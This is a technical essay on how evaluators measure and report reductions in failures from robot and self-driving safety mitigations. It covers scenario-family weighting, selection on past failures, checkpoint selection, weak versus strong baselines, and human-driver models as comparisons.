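Evaluations should report both the share of rollouts in which the mitigation acted and the share of time it was in control. Jones and colleagues report neither, and they didn't test the fallback controller alone. Their arm succeeds in 98.3% of pick-and-place episodes with the fallback and 63.7% without it, but it isn't clear from these results how much of the task the learned policy still does when the fallback is available. If the fallback is a person, the number of interventions also determines how many robots one person can supervise.

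False alarms are interventions in rollouts that would have ended safely. Evaluators can count them only by letting some flagged rollouts continue, which is easy in simulation but may be too dangerous on hardware. The count should come from ordinary use as well as dangerous scenarios. If an arm operates safely in 999 of 1,000 rollouts, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of safe rollouts will raise about ten false alarms for every real failure.

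Delay includes the computing time at each step and the extra time to finish the task. With the AEGIS filter, the average rollout on the longest tasks in the full-action setting took 22.8 seconds instead of 21.0. These averages include timeouts, and collisions can slow the arm. A fairer comparison uses only the scenarios that the robot completes both with and without the filter.

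## How the scenario set changes the reported reduction

A mitigation rarely works equally well in every situation. Suppose a filter reduces a robot arm's collisions from 10% to 2% of rollouts when a glass stands beside its path, but only from 60% to 54% when the glass stands in the path. The overall reduction depends on how much weight the evaluator gives each family of scenarios.

If wᵢ is the weight of family i, and p₀ᵢ and p₁ᵢ are its failure rates without and with the mitigation, then

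relative reduction = 1 − (Σ wᵢp₁ᵢ) / (Σ wᵢp₀ᵢ)

| Weight of glass beside path : in path | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 : 0 | 10% | 2% | 80% |
| 95 : 5 | 12.5% | 4.6% | 63% |
| 50 : 50 | 35% | 28% | 20% |
| 0 : 100 | 60% | 54% | 10% |

The overall reduction is an average of the two families' reductions, 80% and 10%, weighted by each family's share of the baseline's failures rather than its share of the scenarios. When the scenarios are weighted equally between the families, 60 of every 70 baseline collisions happen with the glass in the path, so the overall reduction is much closer to 10% than to 80%. When they are weighted 95 to 5, only about a quarter of the collisions happen with the glass in the path. For any weights, the overall reduction lies between the smallest and largest family reductions.

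If a mitigation halves a type of crash that makes up 30% of a car's crashes in everyday use and leaves the rest unchanged, total crashes fall by 15%.

### Three families of collision in NeuroNCAP

*NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024) is a closed-loop driving test with three families of scenarios. It uses 14 recorded drives from nuScenes, with a neural network trained on each to generate camera images from new positions. The planner being tested receives these images and plans a path, the simulated car follows it, and the network generates the next images from the car's new position.

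In each scenario, the car is on course to collide with another vehicle after about four seconds. In the stationary scenarios, the other vehicle stands in the car's lane. In the frontal scenarios, it drifts into the lane from the opposite direction. Braking only softens this impact, so the car has to steer to avoid it. In the side scenarios, the other vehicle crosses the car's path. Each scenario runs 100 times with small random changes to the other vehicle's position, heading and speed. A run without a collision scores 5 points, and a run with one scores between 0 and 4, depending on how much the car reduced the impact speed.

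Ljungbergh and colleagues tested the planner UniAD with and without an optional final step that shifts the planned path away from the predicted positions of other vehicles. This step cut the collision rate by 60% in the stationary family (from 87.8% to 34.8%), but by only 6% in the frontal family and 1% in the side family. The average over the three families fell from 88.6% to 68.7%, a reduction of 22%.

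The mix of scenario families can also reverse a ranking of planners. A simple rule that brakes for anything less than two seconds ahead collided in 6.0% of stationary rollouts, while VAD, another planner with the same final step, collided in 28.7%. But the rule collided in every frontal and side rollout, so its average collision rate was 68.7%, higher than VAD's 50.7%.

### Retraining two planners

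In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) at the University of Stuttgart and Mercedes-Benz retrained two planners, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive. They searched for manoeuvres by another car that would make each planner crash, and for each manoeuvre they calculated an escape path for the planner to learn from. They dropped the 15% of cases that had no adequate escape and mixed the resulting 50 training scenes per planner with ordinary driving.

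They tested the planners on NeuroNCAP, on ordinary nuScenes drives, and on 156 scenes from *Challenger* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025). In the Challenger scenes, another vehicle cuts in, tailgates or otherwise comes close to the tested car. The test is open-loop, so a collision means the planner's path for the next three seconds would touch something. The four planners that Xu and colleagues tested had collision rates roughly 10 to 27 times as high in these scenes as on ordinary nuScenes drives.

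For comparison, Seyam and colleagues also retrained each planner on 50 scripted scenes with stationary or oncoming vehicles, and on 50 scenes they generated with Challenger's method. The table gives collision rates, averaged over three training runs for each retrained planner.

| Planner and training scenes | NeuroNCAP | Challenger | Ordinary nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive, original | 28.0% | 1.00% | 0.094% |
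| SparseDrive, scenes aimed at it | 12.2% | 0.86% | 0.088% |
| SparseDrive, scripted scenes | 17.9% | 0.91% | 0.116% |
| SparseDrive, Challenger-style scenes | 19.1% | 0.87% | 0.135% |
| DiffusionDrive, original | 37.5% | 1.67% | 0.079% |
| DiffusionDrive, scenes aimed at it | 19.2% | 1.02% | 0.071% |
| DiffusionDrive, scripted scenes | 34.3% | 0.78% | 0.095% |
| DiffusionDrive, Challenger-style scenes | 38.8% | 0.63% | 0.080% |

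Scenes aimed at DiffusionDrive reduced its collision rate by 49% on NeuroNCAP, 39% on Challenger and 10% on ordinary driving. For SparseDrive, the reductions were 56%, 14% and 6%. The changes in ordinary driving are no larger than the spread between training runs, so they may be due to chance. An evaluator can't combine the three rates into one weighted rate, because NeuroNCAP counts rollouts that end in a collision, while the other two tests count planned paths that would lead to one.

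Challenger-style training gave DiffusionDrive its lowest collision rate on Challenger, a reduction of 62%, but no improvement on NeuroNCAP. This is probably because the Challenger method discards any scene in which the car's recorded path would be unsafe, and Seyam and colleagues used that recorded path as the training example. The planner could therefore do well on Challenger by learning to ignore the other vehicle and drive on, which leads to a crash in NeuroNCAP. SparseDrive did improve on NeuroNCAP after the same training, so the effect also depends on the planner.

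### Equal episodes or equal families

The original DiffusionDrive collided in 6.8% of stationary episodes, 57.0% of frontal ones and 50.0% of side ones. If every episode counts equally, its overall collision rate is 29.0%, because roughly half the episodes are stationary. If each scenario family counts equally, as in NeuroNCAP's standard calculation, these figures give 37.9%, close to the 37.5% that Seyam and colleagues report. Using the first method for the original planner and the second for a retrained one could hide a real improvement.

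Seyam and colleagues report scores, but not collision rates, for each scenario family after retraining. Training on scenes aimed at DiffusionDrive reduced the points it lost by 70% in side scenarios and 36% in frontal ones. For SparseDrive, the reductions were 94% and 24%. A benchmark with only frontal scenarios would have made the same training look far less effective.

Changing the weights doesn't always matter this much. If stationary scenarios made up half of the score instead of a third, DiffusionDrive's overall reduction in lost points would be 57% instead of 56%. It loses so few points in stationary scenarios that they have little influence on the result.

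### Training scenes aimed at another planner

Seyam and colleagues also trained each planner on the scenes aimed at the other. DiffusionDrive's collision rate on NeuroNCAP fell by 6.7 percentage points, from 37.5% to 30.8%, compared with 18.3 points when it trained on the scenes aimed at it. SparseDrive's rate fell by 12.3 points, compared with 15.8. The search had found mostly cut-ins and almost no head-on threats against DiffusionDrive, whereas the scenes aimed at SparseDrive were more varied.

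NeuroNCAP is a reasonably neutral benchmark for comparing the two planners because it targets neither, unlike a test set built by searching for one planner's failures. Before retraining, SparseDrive hit the attacking car in 32 of the 50 scenes aimed at it, and DiffusionDrive did so in 26 of the 50 aimed at it. A large improvement on those scenes would show that retraining had fixed some of the planner's known weaknesses, but the improvement could be much smaller on scenes aimed at a different planner.

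### A reduction that changes sign

*CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) used NeuroNCAP to test UniAD and SparseDrive before and after retraining them on 100 generated emergencies mixed with ordinary drives. It ran each version 2,000 times.

| Collision rate | UniAD, before → after | SparseDrive, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal | 90.2% → 94.0% | 69.0% → 50.6% |
| Stationary | 33.1% → 23.1% | 56.3% → 19.7% |
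| Side | 76.8% → 78.4% | 32.8% → 14.4% |
| Average of the three | 66.7% → 65.2% | 52.7% → 28.2% |

SparseDrive improved in every scenario family, by 27% in frontal scenarios, 65% in stationary ones and 56% in side ones, and by 46% overall. The original SparseDrive collided far more often in these tests than in Seyam and colleagues', so the two papers' reductions are not directly comparable.

UniAD's overall 2% reduction in collisions is small enough to be due to chance, and different scenario weights could turn it into an increase. Collisions fell by 30% in stationary scenarios but rose slightly in frontal and side scenarios. If frontal and side scenarios have equal weight, the retraining reduces collisions overall only when stationary scenarios have more than about 21% of the total weight. Collisions fall by 6% when stationary scenarios have half the weight and rise by 3% when they are left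 out.

An open-loop test gave very different results. On 20 generated emergencies that Theocharous and colleagues had kept out of training, the share of UniAD's planned paths that would hit something within three seconds fell from 9.64% to 3.63%, a reduction of 62%. SparseDrive's share fell by only 29%, although it improved much more when it drove. On ordinary nuScenes drives, SparseDrive's share rose from 0.23% to 0.34%. These rates are low, but SparseDrive may have become worse at ordinary driving, which a test on emergencies alone would not show.

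### Overlap between training and test scenarios

A planner may do well in a test because it was trained on very similar scenarios. Theocharous and colleagues made 188 usable scenarios from 53 recorded drives, about 3.5 per drive. With a random split, most test scenarios would have shared a street, and perhaps a vehicle, with a training scenario, so they kept all variants of a drive on the same side of the split. Seyam and colleagues made their training scenes from the training part of nuScenes, while NeuroNCAP uses the validation part and a different image-generation method.

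*Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety with Collision Scenario Integration* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) randomly splits 1,902 generated crashes into 1,702 for training and 200 for testing. The paper doesn't mention keeping similar crashes or stretches of road in the same set. The test can show whether the planner learned to handle crashes from this generator, but it is weaker evidence about crashes from another source.

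Theocharous and colleagues, like Ruan and colleagues, report the best of several saved versions of a model. They trained SparseDrive for five passes through the data but chose the version from the second, when closed-loop performance peaked. The 28.2% collision rate is therefore somewhat optimistic. They could have avoided this by choosing the version on one group of scenarios and reporting results on another.

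It is harder to judge how similar the types of danger are. The emergencies in *CriticalScenes* involve crossing and head-on vehicles, much like NeuroNCAP's, so the test covers new streets more than new dangers. Yet Seyam and colleagues' scripted scenes match two of NeuroNCAP's three families, and training on them barely helped DiffusionDrive. Neither benchmark includes pedestrians. A family that a test leaves out has zero weight, so these results can't show whether the retrained planners are safer around pedestrians.

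### Keeping scenarios because a policy failed

Developers often build a test set from past failures. This creates a false improvement whenever chance affects the outcome, as does rerunning only the failed rollouts of a test. For example, a policy that fails half the time in each of 200 scenarios will fail in roughly 100 of them if each is run once. If the evaluator keeps only those 100, the unchanged policy will fail in about 50 of them on a rerun, which looks like a 50% reduction.

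The size of this effect depends on how consistently the policy fails. If f is the probability of failure in a scenario, then

apparent reduction without any change = 1 − (average of f²) / (average of f)

If a policy either always fails or never fails in each scenario, the apparent reduction is zero. Suppose instead that it always fails in 100 scenarios and fails 10% of the time in another 900. The first run produces about 190 failures. Rerunning the same policy on those 190 scenarios produces about 109 failures, an apparent reduction of 43%.

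In Pasch and colleagues' tests of navigation software, this effect would be small in the safety set, where nearly all failures were systematic, and much larger in the performance set, where most were random.

Simulated tests are often less repeatable than they look. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), Osikowicz and colleagues found that a third of the driving scenarios they ran in the simulator CARLA could give different results on a rerun. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports a much lower share of 1% to 5%, depending on the definition of a failure. Failures are probably less repeatable than tests in general, because many are borderline cases. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) reports that many of the failures a search found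 in Baidu's driving software Apollo were not fully reproducible. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists possible causes of inconsistent results for a mobile robot, such as communication delays and variations in computing time.

### The same problem with speed cameras

Statisticians call this effect regression to the mean, and road-safety researchers have dealt with it for decades. British authorities placed speed cameras partly at sites that had recently had many collisions. Some of those sites had had a few bad years by chance, and their collision counts would have fallen even without a camera.

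*The Effectiveness of Speed Cameras* (Allsop, 2010) reviews an analysis of 216 urban sites. At sites with mobile cameras, the estimated fall in fatal and serious collisions was 51.6% after allowing for the national trend, but 17.6% after also allowing for regression to the mean. At sites with fixed cameras, the same further adjustment reduced the estimate from 38.9% to 23.5%.

The analysts made this correction with the Empirical Bayes method, which estimates a site's usual collision rate as a weighted average of its own record and the average for similar sites. Deciding which sites are similar is difficult. Allsop thinks the correction was probably too large, because engineers and police had chosen the camera sites for their history of speed-related collisions as well as for a high number of collisions. Those sites may really have been more dangerous than the ordinary roads in the comparison.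 He still concludes that the cameras prevented many deaths and serious injuries.

### Fresh runs of both policies

A robot evaluator can fix this more easily than a road authority, because robot tests can be repeated. The evaluator uses the first results only to choose the scenarios, then runs both the original and the mitigated policy on them with new random seeds. In the example with 200 scenarios, a filter that prevents a fifth of failures would lower the failure rate from 50% to 40% in the new runs, which is the correct 20% reduction. If the evaluator instead compared the mitigated policy with the recorded failures, the baseline's failure rate would be 100% and the same filter would appear to achieve a 60% reduction. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* recommends a similar check for medical programmes, using a control group or a period without any intervention.

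Fresh runs remove the effect of luck, but the test set still favours any policy that fails in different scenarios from the baseline. Suppose policy A has a 90% chance of failing in each cut-in scenario and a 10% chance in each head-on scenario, and policy B has the reverse. With equal numbers of each type, both fail half the time. If the evaluator keeps only the scenarios in which A failed, 90% of them are cut-ins. In fresh runs on that set, A fails 82% of the time and B 18%, so B appears to reduce failures by 78%. If the evaluator had kept the scenarios in which B failed, A would have appeared to reduce failures by 78%.

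Wang and colleagues' results may be an example of this. They tested their retrained planner on hard samples, taken from ordinary driving, in which the original planner had collided or come too close to a collision. Its overall score rose from 0.264 to 0.400 on these samples but stayed almost the same on the full test set, at 0.832 compared with 0.833. The share of samples with a safe time to collision rose from 0.7% to 30.8% on the hard samples but fell from 95.1% to 94.7% on the full set. If the hard samples came from that test set, the planner must have got worse in about 2% of the samples to cancel out the gain.

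The evaluator can avoid this by selecting scenarios with a third policy that isn't part of the comparison. Alternatively, they can add a random sample of the scenarios that the baseline passed and weight the two groups by their original sizes. Failures that the new policy introduces then count in the result.

### The case for adversarial sets

Ordinary scenarios alone are a poor test of how a policy handles danger, because they expose failures more slowly than constructed emergencies do. On the 14 recorded drives behind NeuroNCAP, at most 0.21% of UniAD's planned paths would have led to a collision. In the emergencies that Ljungbergh and colleagues built from the same drives, UniAD collided 68.7% of the time in its usual configuration.

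An adversarial test can also be useful without weighting its scenarios by how often they occur. Ljungbergh and colleagues call their benchmark "necessary but not sufficient" for good driving and argue that a planner that can't handle every scenario is unsafe. VAD hits stationary vehicles far more often than a simple braking rule does, which is a fault however rarely the situation occurs. Scenes chosen because one planner failed can also reveal faults in others. When Xu and colleagues kept only the scenes in which one planner had failed, many of those scenes also caused the other three to fail.

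If the evaluator publishes the failure rates for each scenario family, readers can apply weights that suit their own use, or check whether a conclusion holds under any weights. In Theocharous and colleagues' tests, SparseDrive's measured reduction is at least 27% for every mix of the three families. UniAD's result ranges from a 4% increase to a 30% reduction, so whether its retraining helped depends on the mix.

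## How the comparison policy changes the reported reduction

The size of a reduction also depends on which policy an evaluator compares against, even if the scenarios and the failure label stay the same. On RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, one mitigated policy failed in 13.30% of rollouts. That rate is 8% below the original policy's, 36% below that of a copy of the original with extra training on random data, and 5% below that of the same copy with a runtime gate added.

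### Five kinds of baseline

| Baseline | Question that the comparison answers |
|---|---|
| The original policy, unchanged | Would a user gain by switching to the mitigated policy? |
| The original policy with equal extra training on random data | Does the method help more than ordinary extra training? |
| The randomly retrained policy with the same gate | Does the choice of training data help when both policies have a gate? |
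| An older mitigation | Is the new method better than what already exists? |
| A simple scripted controller | Is the learned method worth its complexity? |

Seyam and colleagues compared their retrained planners with both the originals and versions retrained by other methods. Retraining on their scenes cut SparseDrive's collision rate on the NeuroNCAP driving test by 56% compared with the original planner. The reduction was 49% compared with retraining on an equal number of recovery scenes, in which the car has strayed from its path and must steer back, and 32% compared with retraining on scripted emergencies.

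A scripted controller can be surprisingly hard to beat. In the tests by Ljungbergh and colleagues, the final step that shifts UniAD's path away from other vehicles cut its collision rate by 22%, to 68.7%. The simple braking rule, which used UniAD's object detections, collided in 69.9% of rollouts, so UniAD with the final step had only 2% fewer collisions than the rule. With stationary obstacles, the rule collided in 9.6% of rollouts, compared with 34.8% for UniAD with the final step.

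A simple rule can also provide the training examples for the comparison policy. Seyam and colleagues trained DiffusionDrive on scripted emergencies paired with calculated escape paths, and its collision rate fell from 37.5% to 30.8%. When they trained it on the same scenes paired with braking as hard as possible, the rate fell to 33.1%. Training on the calculated paths therefore reduced collisions by 18% compared with the original planner, but by 7% compared with training on braking. They explain that stopping usually works in these scenes because there is only one threatening vehicle and no cross traffic.

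### Retraining on predicted failures

The RoboTwin figures come from He and colleagues, whose simulated four-legged robot failed 3.58 times per 10,000 rollouts. They ran the original policy, recorded which rollouts failed, and trained a small neural network, the criticality model, to score how risky a situation is. They used the scores to select training situations for a copy of the policy, favoring risky ones, and then reweighted the selected examples to approximate their original frequencies.

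The retrained copy is a specialist for risky situations. During a rollout, a gate switches to the specialist if the risk score exceeds a threshold and otherwise uses the original policy. He and colleagues keep the original because retraining can make the specialist perform worse in ordinary situations.

They tested the method in five settings:

- Go2, the four-legged robot, walks over bumps and hollows in simulation.
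- In ManiSkill, a simulated arm stacks a cube or inserts a peg while outside forces disturb it.
- LIBERO has 40 tasks for a simulated arm.
- RoboTwin has 50 tasks for a simulated robot with two arms.
- A physical arm running π0.5 puts a banana on a plate.

Each setting has four conditions: the original policy, random retraining, random retraining with the gate, and guided retraining with the gate. On LIBERO, RoboTwin and the physical arm, random and guided retraining started from the same policy and used the same number of demonstrations and training steps.

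The table gives failure rates, with the relative reduction achieved by guided retraining in brackets. The Go2 figures are failures per 10,000 rollouts.

| Test | Guided, with gate | Original policy | Random retraining | Random retraining, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go2 | 1.47 | 3.58 (59%) | 3.57 (59%) | 3.38 (57%) |
| ManiSkill | 2.08% | 5.84% (64%) | 3.27% (36%) | 3.27% (36%) |
| LIBERO | 1.40% | 1.87% (25%) | 1.82% (23%) | 1.68% (17%) |
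| RoboTwin | 13.30% | 14.40% (8%) | 20.70% (36%) | 14.00% (5%) |
| Physical arm | 3.72% | 11.15% (67%) | 18.05% (79%) | 8.53% (56%) |

He et al. measure the reductions in their abstract against the original policy. On RoboTwin and the physical arm, this gives a smaller reduction than comparing against a randomly retrained policy, because random retraining made both policies worse. The 36% reduction relative to random retraining on RoboTwin is mostly due to that worsening. On ManiSkill, random retraining alone cut failures by 44%, so additional training of any kind might have produced much of the 64% reduction.

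### How much the gate contributes

On RoboTwin, adding the gate to the randomly retrained policy lowered its failure rate from 20.70% to 14.00%. Guided retraining with the gate was only 0.7 percentage points better. Without the gate, the specialist failed in 16.30% of rollouts, more often than the original policy.

The gate used the specialist in 124 of the 1,000 RoboTwin episodes. The gated system repaired 19 of the original policy's failures and introduced 8 new ones (McNemar's test, p = 0.052). Random retraining, with its own best gate threshold, also repaired 19 but introduced 15. Guided retraining therefore led to seven fewer failures than random retraining in 1,000 episodes, a difference that could well be due to chance.

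On ManiSkill, the gate makes no difference because its threshold is zero, so the retrained policy always acts. On Go2, six rounds of guided training with a threshold of 0.8 lowered the failure rate from 3.58 to 2.43 in 10,000. Changing the threshold to 0.5, without more training, lowered it to 1.47, and that change accounts for nearly half of the total reduction.

On LIBERO and RoboTwin, the gate also reads the starting positions of objects directly from the simulator, whereas the original policy has to work from camera images. Random retraining with the gate is the fairer baseline for judging the training method, because both sides of the comparison then have this information.

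### How far the results can be trusted

Most of these failures are not catastrophes. In the four manipulation tests, a rollout fails if the robot doesn't complete the task, so the reduction of up to 79% on the physical arm means it failed to put the banana on the plate less often. On Go2, failures include falls and body contacts above 80 newtons, but also getting stuck and running out of time. He et al. don't report these separately, so much of the 59% reduction could come from fewer harmless delays.

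The comparison on Go2 is also uneven. Guided training ran for six rounds and random retraining for three, with different training settings and amounts of data. After three rounds of each, the failure rate was 2.48 in 10,000 with guided training and 3.89 in 10,000 with random retraining. He and colleagues acknowledge that even the three-round comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing risky scenarios.

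Matching the number of demonstrations doesn't equalize the total effort either. The criticality model for LIBERO learned from 40,000 additional scenes, while each retrained policy used about 1,000 demonstrations. He et al. do not claim that their method takes less total effort.

The strength of the statistical evidence on LIBERO depends on the baseline. Guided retraining lowered the failure rate by 0.47 percentage points compared with the original policy (95% interval 0.12 to 0.82). Compared with random retraining plus the gate, the difference was 0.28 points, and the 95% interval (−0.10 to 0.67) includes zero.

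The 50 trials on the physical arm oversampled risky scenes, so their effective sample size was only 12.44. With the gate, guided and random retraining differed by 4.81 points, with an interval of 0.00 to 9.90. For the gated results, He and colleagues ran the original policy and both retrained versions separately in the same 50 scenes, then counted the outcome of whichever policy the gate would have chosen. This is reasonable because the gate decides only once, before the arm moves.

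These intervals don't include the variation between training runs, which He and colleagues did not measure. This variation can be large, as Fan and colleagues found when they repeated their retraining of π0.5.

### Choosing the best checkpoint on test data

Engineers usually save several versions of a policy, called checkpoints, during training. If they test all of them and report the lowest failure rate, that rate is partly luck. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true failure rate of 10%, the same as the original policy, and each gets a separate test of 200 rollouts. The lowest of the ten measured failure rates will be about 6.8% on average, an apparent reduction of almost a third.

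The bias is smaller in larger tests. He and colleagues gave each ManiSkill checkpoint 25,000 rollouts per task, so chance moves the average rate by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Random retraining reached its lowest rate, 3.27%, in round 10 and finished at 3.36% in round 12.

In that case, selecting the best round made the improvement from guided retraining look slightly smaller, because the selection favored the comparison policy. The same happened on Go2. After three rounds, guided training was 36% better than random retraining, but 31% better than the best of the three random rounds. He and colleagues warn that such best-round figures may be optimistic.

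Selection inflates the reported reduction when only the mitigated policy benefits from it. For example, Theocharous and colleagues compared the best of several retrained versions of SparseDrive with the original planner, which had only one version. They avoided this bias for the gate thresholds by choosing them on separate rollouts, but not for the comparisons that used the best retraining round.

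### Three collision rates for one planner

Even the failure rate of the same unmodified policy can differ between papers. Seyam and colleagues report that SparseDrive collided in 28.0% of NeuroNCAP rollouts before retraining, while Theocharous and colleagues report 52.7%. *ImagiDrive* (2025) reports 93.9%, and *ColaVLA* (2025) and *AutoVLA-D* (2026) report about the same figure.

The gap between 28.0% and 52.7% is too large to be due to chance, since Theocharous and colleagues ran 2,000 rollouts. Different weighting of the three scenario families can't explain it either, because both papers weight them equally. Even the family with the fewest collisions in Theocharous and colleagues' tests had a collision rate of 32.8%, so no weighting of their results could produce 28.0%.

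The two teams probably tested the same SparseDrive model. On ordinary nuScenes drives, Seyam and colleagues found that its planned path was on average 0.609 metres from the recorded one and its collision rate was 0.094%. Averaging Theocharous and colleagues' results over the same three time points gives 0.61 metres and 0.10%. Both teams also found that SparseDrive usually detected the threatening vehicle in NeuroNCAP, so the difference probably arises later, when the planner chooses a path or the simulator turns that path into movement.

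The stationary scenarios account for at least two thirds of the gap between the overall rates. Seyam and colleagues report an average score of 4.935 out of 5 in these scenarios. Every collision lowers a rollout's score by at least one point, so SparseDrive collided in at most 6.5% of those rollouts. Theocharous and colleagues measured a collision rate of 56.3%.

Post-processing can have an effect of this size. Adding a collision-avoidance step to the planner VAD lowered its rate from 92.5% to 50.7% in Ljungbergh and colleagues' tests. *SparseDrive* (2024) describes a built-in step that lowers the scores of candidate paths likely to cause a collision. The two teams' results could differ if only one of them ran the planner with this step. Seyam and colleagues say they left the released planner's processing unchanged, while Theocharous and colleagues don't mention the step.

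Simulator settings are another possible cause. According to *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), NeuroNCAP makes the car follow its recorded path for the first two or three planning steps. It also has a separate braking controller for planners that output a path of all zeros. A change to either could affect whether the car stops in time, but neither team describes its settings in enough detail to check.

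The two papers therefore aren't enough to establish the cause. There is some evidence that Theocharous and colleagues' simulator works as intended, because UniAD collided in 66.7% of their rollouts, close to the 68.7% that Ljungbergh and colleagues measured with post-processing. The similar rates don't rule out a problem specific to SparseDrive. Seyam and colleagues tested neither planner from the original benchmark, so there is no similar check on their set-up.

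A low collision rate also doesn't guarantee good driving. *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) describes a faulty model that scored above 4.0 on NeuroNCAP because it avoided the road and never met the planned hazards. The unmodified SparseDrive scored 4.009 in Seyam and colleagues' tests. Nothing suggests that it left the road, but its score alone can't rule that out.

Retraining helped SparseDrive in both papers, but comparing a rate from one paper with a rate from the other would be misleading. Seyam and colleagues' retrained planner, at 12.2%, is 77% below Theocharous and colleagues' baseline. Theocharous and colleagues' retrained planner, at 28.2%, looks no better than Seyam and colleagues' original. Researchers should therefore rerun the baseline in their own set-up instead of copying a published rate.

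### Weak and strong baselines

A weak baseline makes many mistakes that almost any fix would prevent. Suppose a robot arm with a misaligned camera breaks a glass in 40% of rollouts, and aligning the camera lowers this to 10%, a 75% reduction. A new filter that lowers the rate to 8% achieves an 80% reduction compared with the arm before alignment, but only 20% compared with the arm after alignment.

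An evaluator can also create a weak baseline by removing a part that normally belongs to the system. *ImagiDrive* lists UniAD's collision rate as 88.6%, measured without UniAD's usual post-processing. The best version of ImagiDrive collided in 44.9% of rollouts, which is 49% lower than that rate and 35% lower than the 68.7% for UniAD in its normal configuration.

Comparing against an unfinished version of the mitigated policy can have the same effect. Before retraining SparseDrive, Theocharous and colleagues gave it nine additional paths to choose from, which raised its collision rate from 52.7% to 57.0%. The final rate of 28.2% is 51% below the unfinished version's rate and 46% below the original planner's. The comparison with the unfinished version shows that the extra paths alone didn't cause the improvement, but no one would choose to use that version as a planner.

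When the comparison policy rarely fails, a small absolute drop in the failure rate can be a large relative reduction. In He and colleagues' tests, guided retraining lowered the failure rate by 0.47 percentage points on LIBERO and by 1.10 points on RoboTwin. The relative reduction was 25% on LIBERO but only 8% on RoboTwin, because the original LIBERO policy rarely failed. The LIBERO improvement amounts to about 28 fewer failures in 6,000 rollouts.

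Gains over strong baselines can still be important. If each failure injured someone, preventing 28 would matter a great deal. The remaining failures may also be harder to fix than those earlier improvements removed, but a relative reduction doesn't measure that difficulty.

### The case for the original policy

The original policy is usually the right baseline for someone deciding whether to adopt a mitigation, because it is what they would otherwise run. An owner of the RoboTwin system would see failures fall from 14.40% to 13.30% of rollouts. The 36% reduction compared with random retraining has no practical value to that owner, who would have no reason to install the randomly retrained policy when it fails more often than the original. Nor would the owner need to know whether the improvement came from the training data or the gate, as long as the product includes both.

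Researchers need the other baselines to find out why a method works. Without the random-retraining baseline, they couldn't tell that ordinary extra training had already cut ManiSkill's failures by 44%. A paper can report both comparisons, as long as it says which one its headline figure uses.

The original system should also include whatever safeguards its users already have. If a warehouse robot normally runs with an emergency stop, the baseline is the robot with the emergency stop switched on. If a simple braking rule is available and works better than the learned policy, a sensible user would run that rule, so the new mitigation has to improve on it.

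## Human drivers as the baseline for automated vehicles

Someone who doesn't take a driverless taxi will usually travel in a car with a human driver, so human driving is the natural baseline for an automated car. Evaluators can simulate real crashes with the automated system driving one of the cars, then again with a model of a human driver in its place. They can also compare the crash rates per mile of automated and human-driven cars on public roads.

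### Replaying fatal crashes with a model driver

In 2022, the driverless-taxi company Waymo released *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, a study by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues that used simulated crashes from Waymo's earlier *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*. An engineering firm had reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from between 2008 and 2017. Of 107 such crashes, 72 had adequate records and involved a vehicle and road that suited Waymo's software.

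The researchers ran 91 simulations, each with the software in place of one driver. In 52 of them, the software replaced the driver whose unexpected action had started the crash, and avoided all 52 crashes by not repeating that action. In the other 39, it had to respond to someone else's mistake. It avoided 20 of these crashes without an emergency manoeuvre, for example by slowing early, and in three it was hit from behind and could not prevent the crash. Scanlon and colleagues ran the model driver in the remaining 16, where the software had to brake or swerve hard.

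They call the model NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". It represents a driver who is always sober and never looks away from the danger, which no real driver can always manage. When another road user does something surprising, the simulated driver reacts after a delay that the researchers estimated from recordings of human drivers. The delay is longer if the danger takes longer to become obvious. The simulated driver then brakes, reaching a deceleration of 8.3 m/s² in about 0.3 seconds, and may also swerve.

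| Result in the 16 conflicts | Waymo's software | Model driver |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes avoided | 12 (75%) | 10 (62.5%) |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk from the original crashes | 93% | 84% |

The software reduced crashes by 75% compared with the original drivers, all of whom crashed, and by 33% (from six to four) compared with the model driver. The model driver is the fairer baseline, since the original drivers' failure rate is 100% only because the set consists entirely of fatal crashes.

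The difference in crashes between the software and the model could easily be due to chance. The model crashed in six scenarios, including all four in which the software crashed, so the outcomes differed in only two. The injury results favor the software a little more consistently, because its injury risk was lower in all six scenarios. Scanlon and colleagues attribute this mainly to the software's faster reactions.

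The test also covers only the last moments before a crash. The model takes over at the position and speed that Waymo's software had chosen, so the software's earlier caution or mistakes affect the model's result. In one scenario, the model had a higher injury risk than the original driver, who had been travelling slightly slower than the software.

### The careful and competent driver of Regulation No. 157

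A model of a human driver can also set a legal standard. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane and do all the driving for part of a trip. According to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), such a system must minimise risk at least as well as a "careful and competent" human driver. The regulation offers two models of that driver. One, from Japanese experts, is based on a reaction time. The other, the fuzzy safety model, rates danger on a graded scale.

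*Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) explains that Regulation No. 157 uses simulations of a skilled and attentive driver to separate preventable collisions from unpreventable ones in three types of scenario. The automated system must avoid the preventable ones. If Waymo's study had applied this rule with NIEON as the model driver, the software would have had no preventable collisions, because NIEON crashed in the same four scenarios as the software. The same 16 simulations would then have given a perfect result instead of a 75% avoidance rate.

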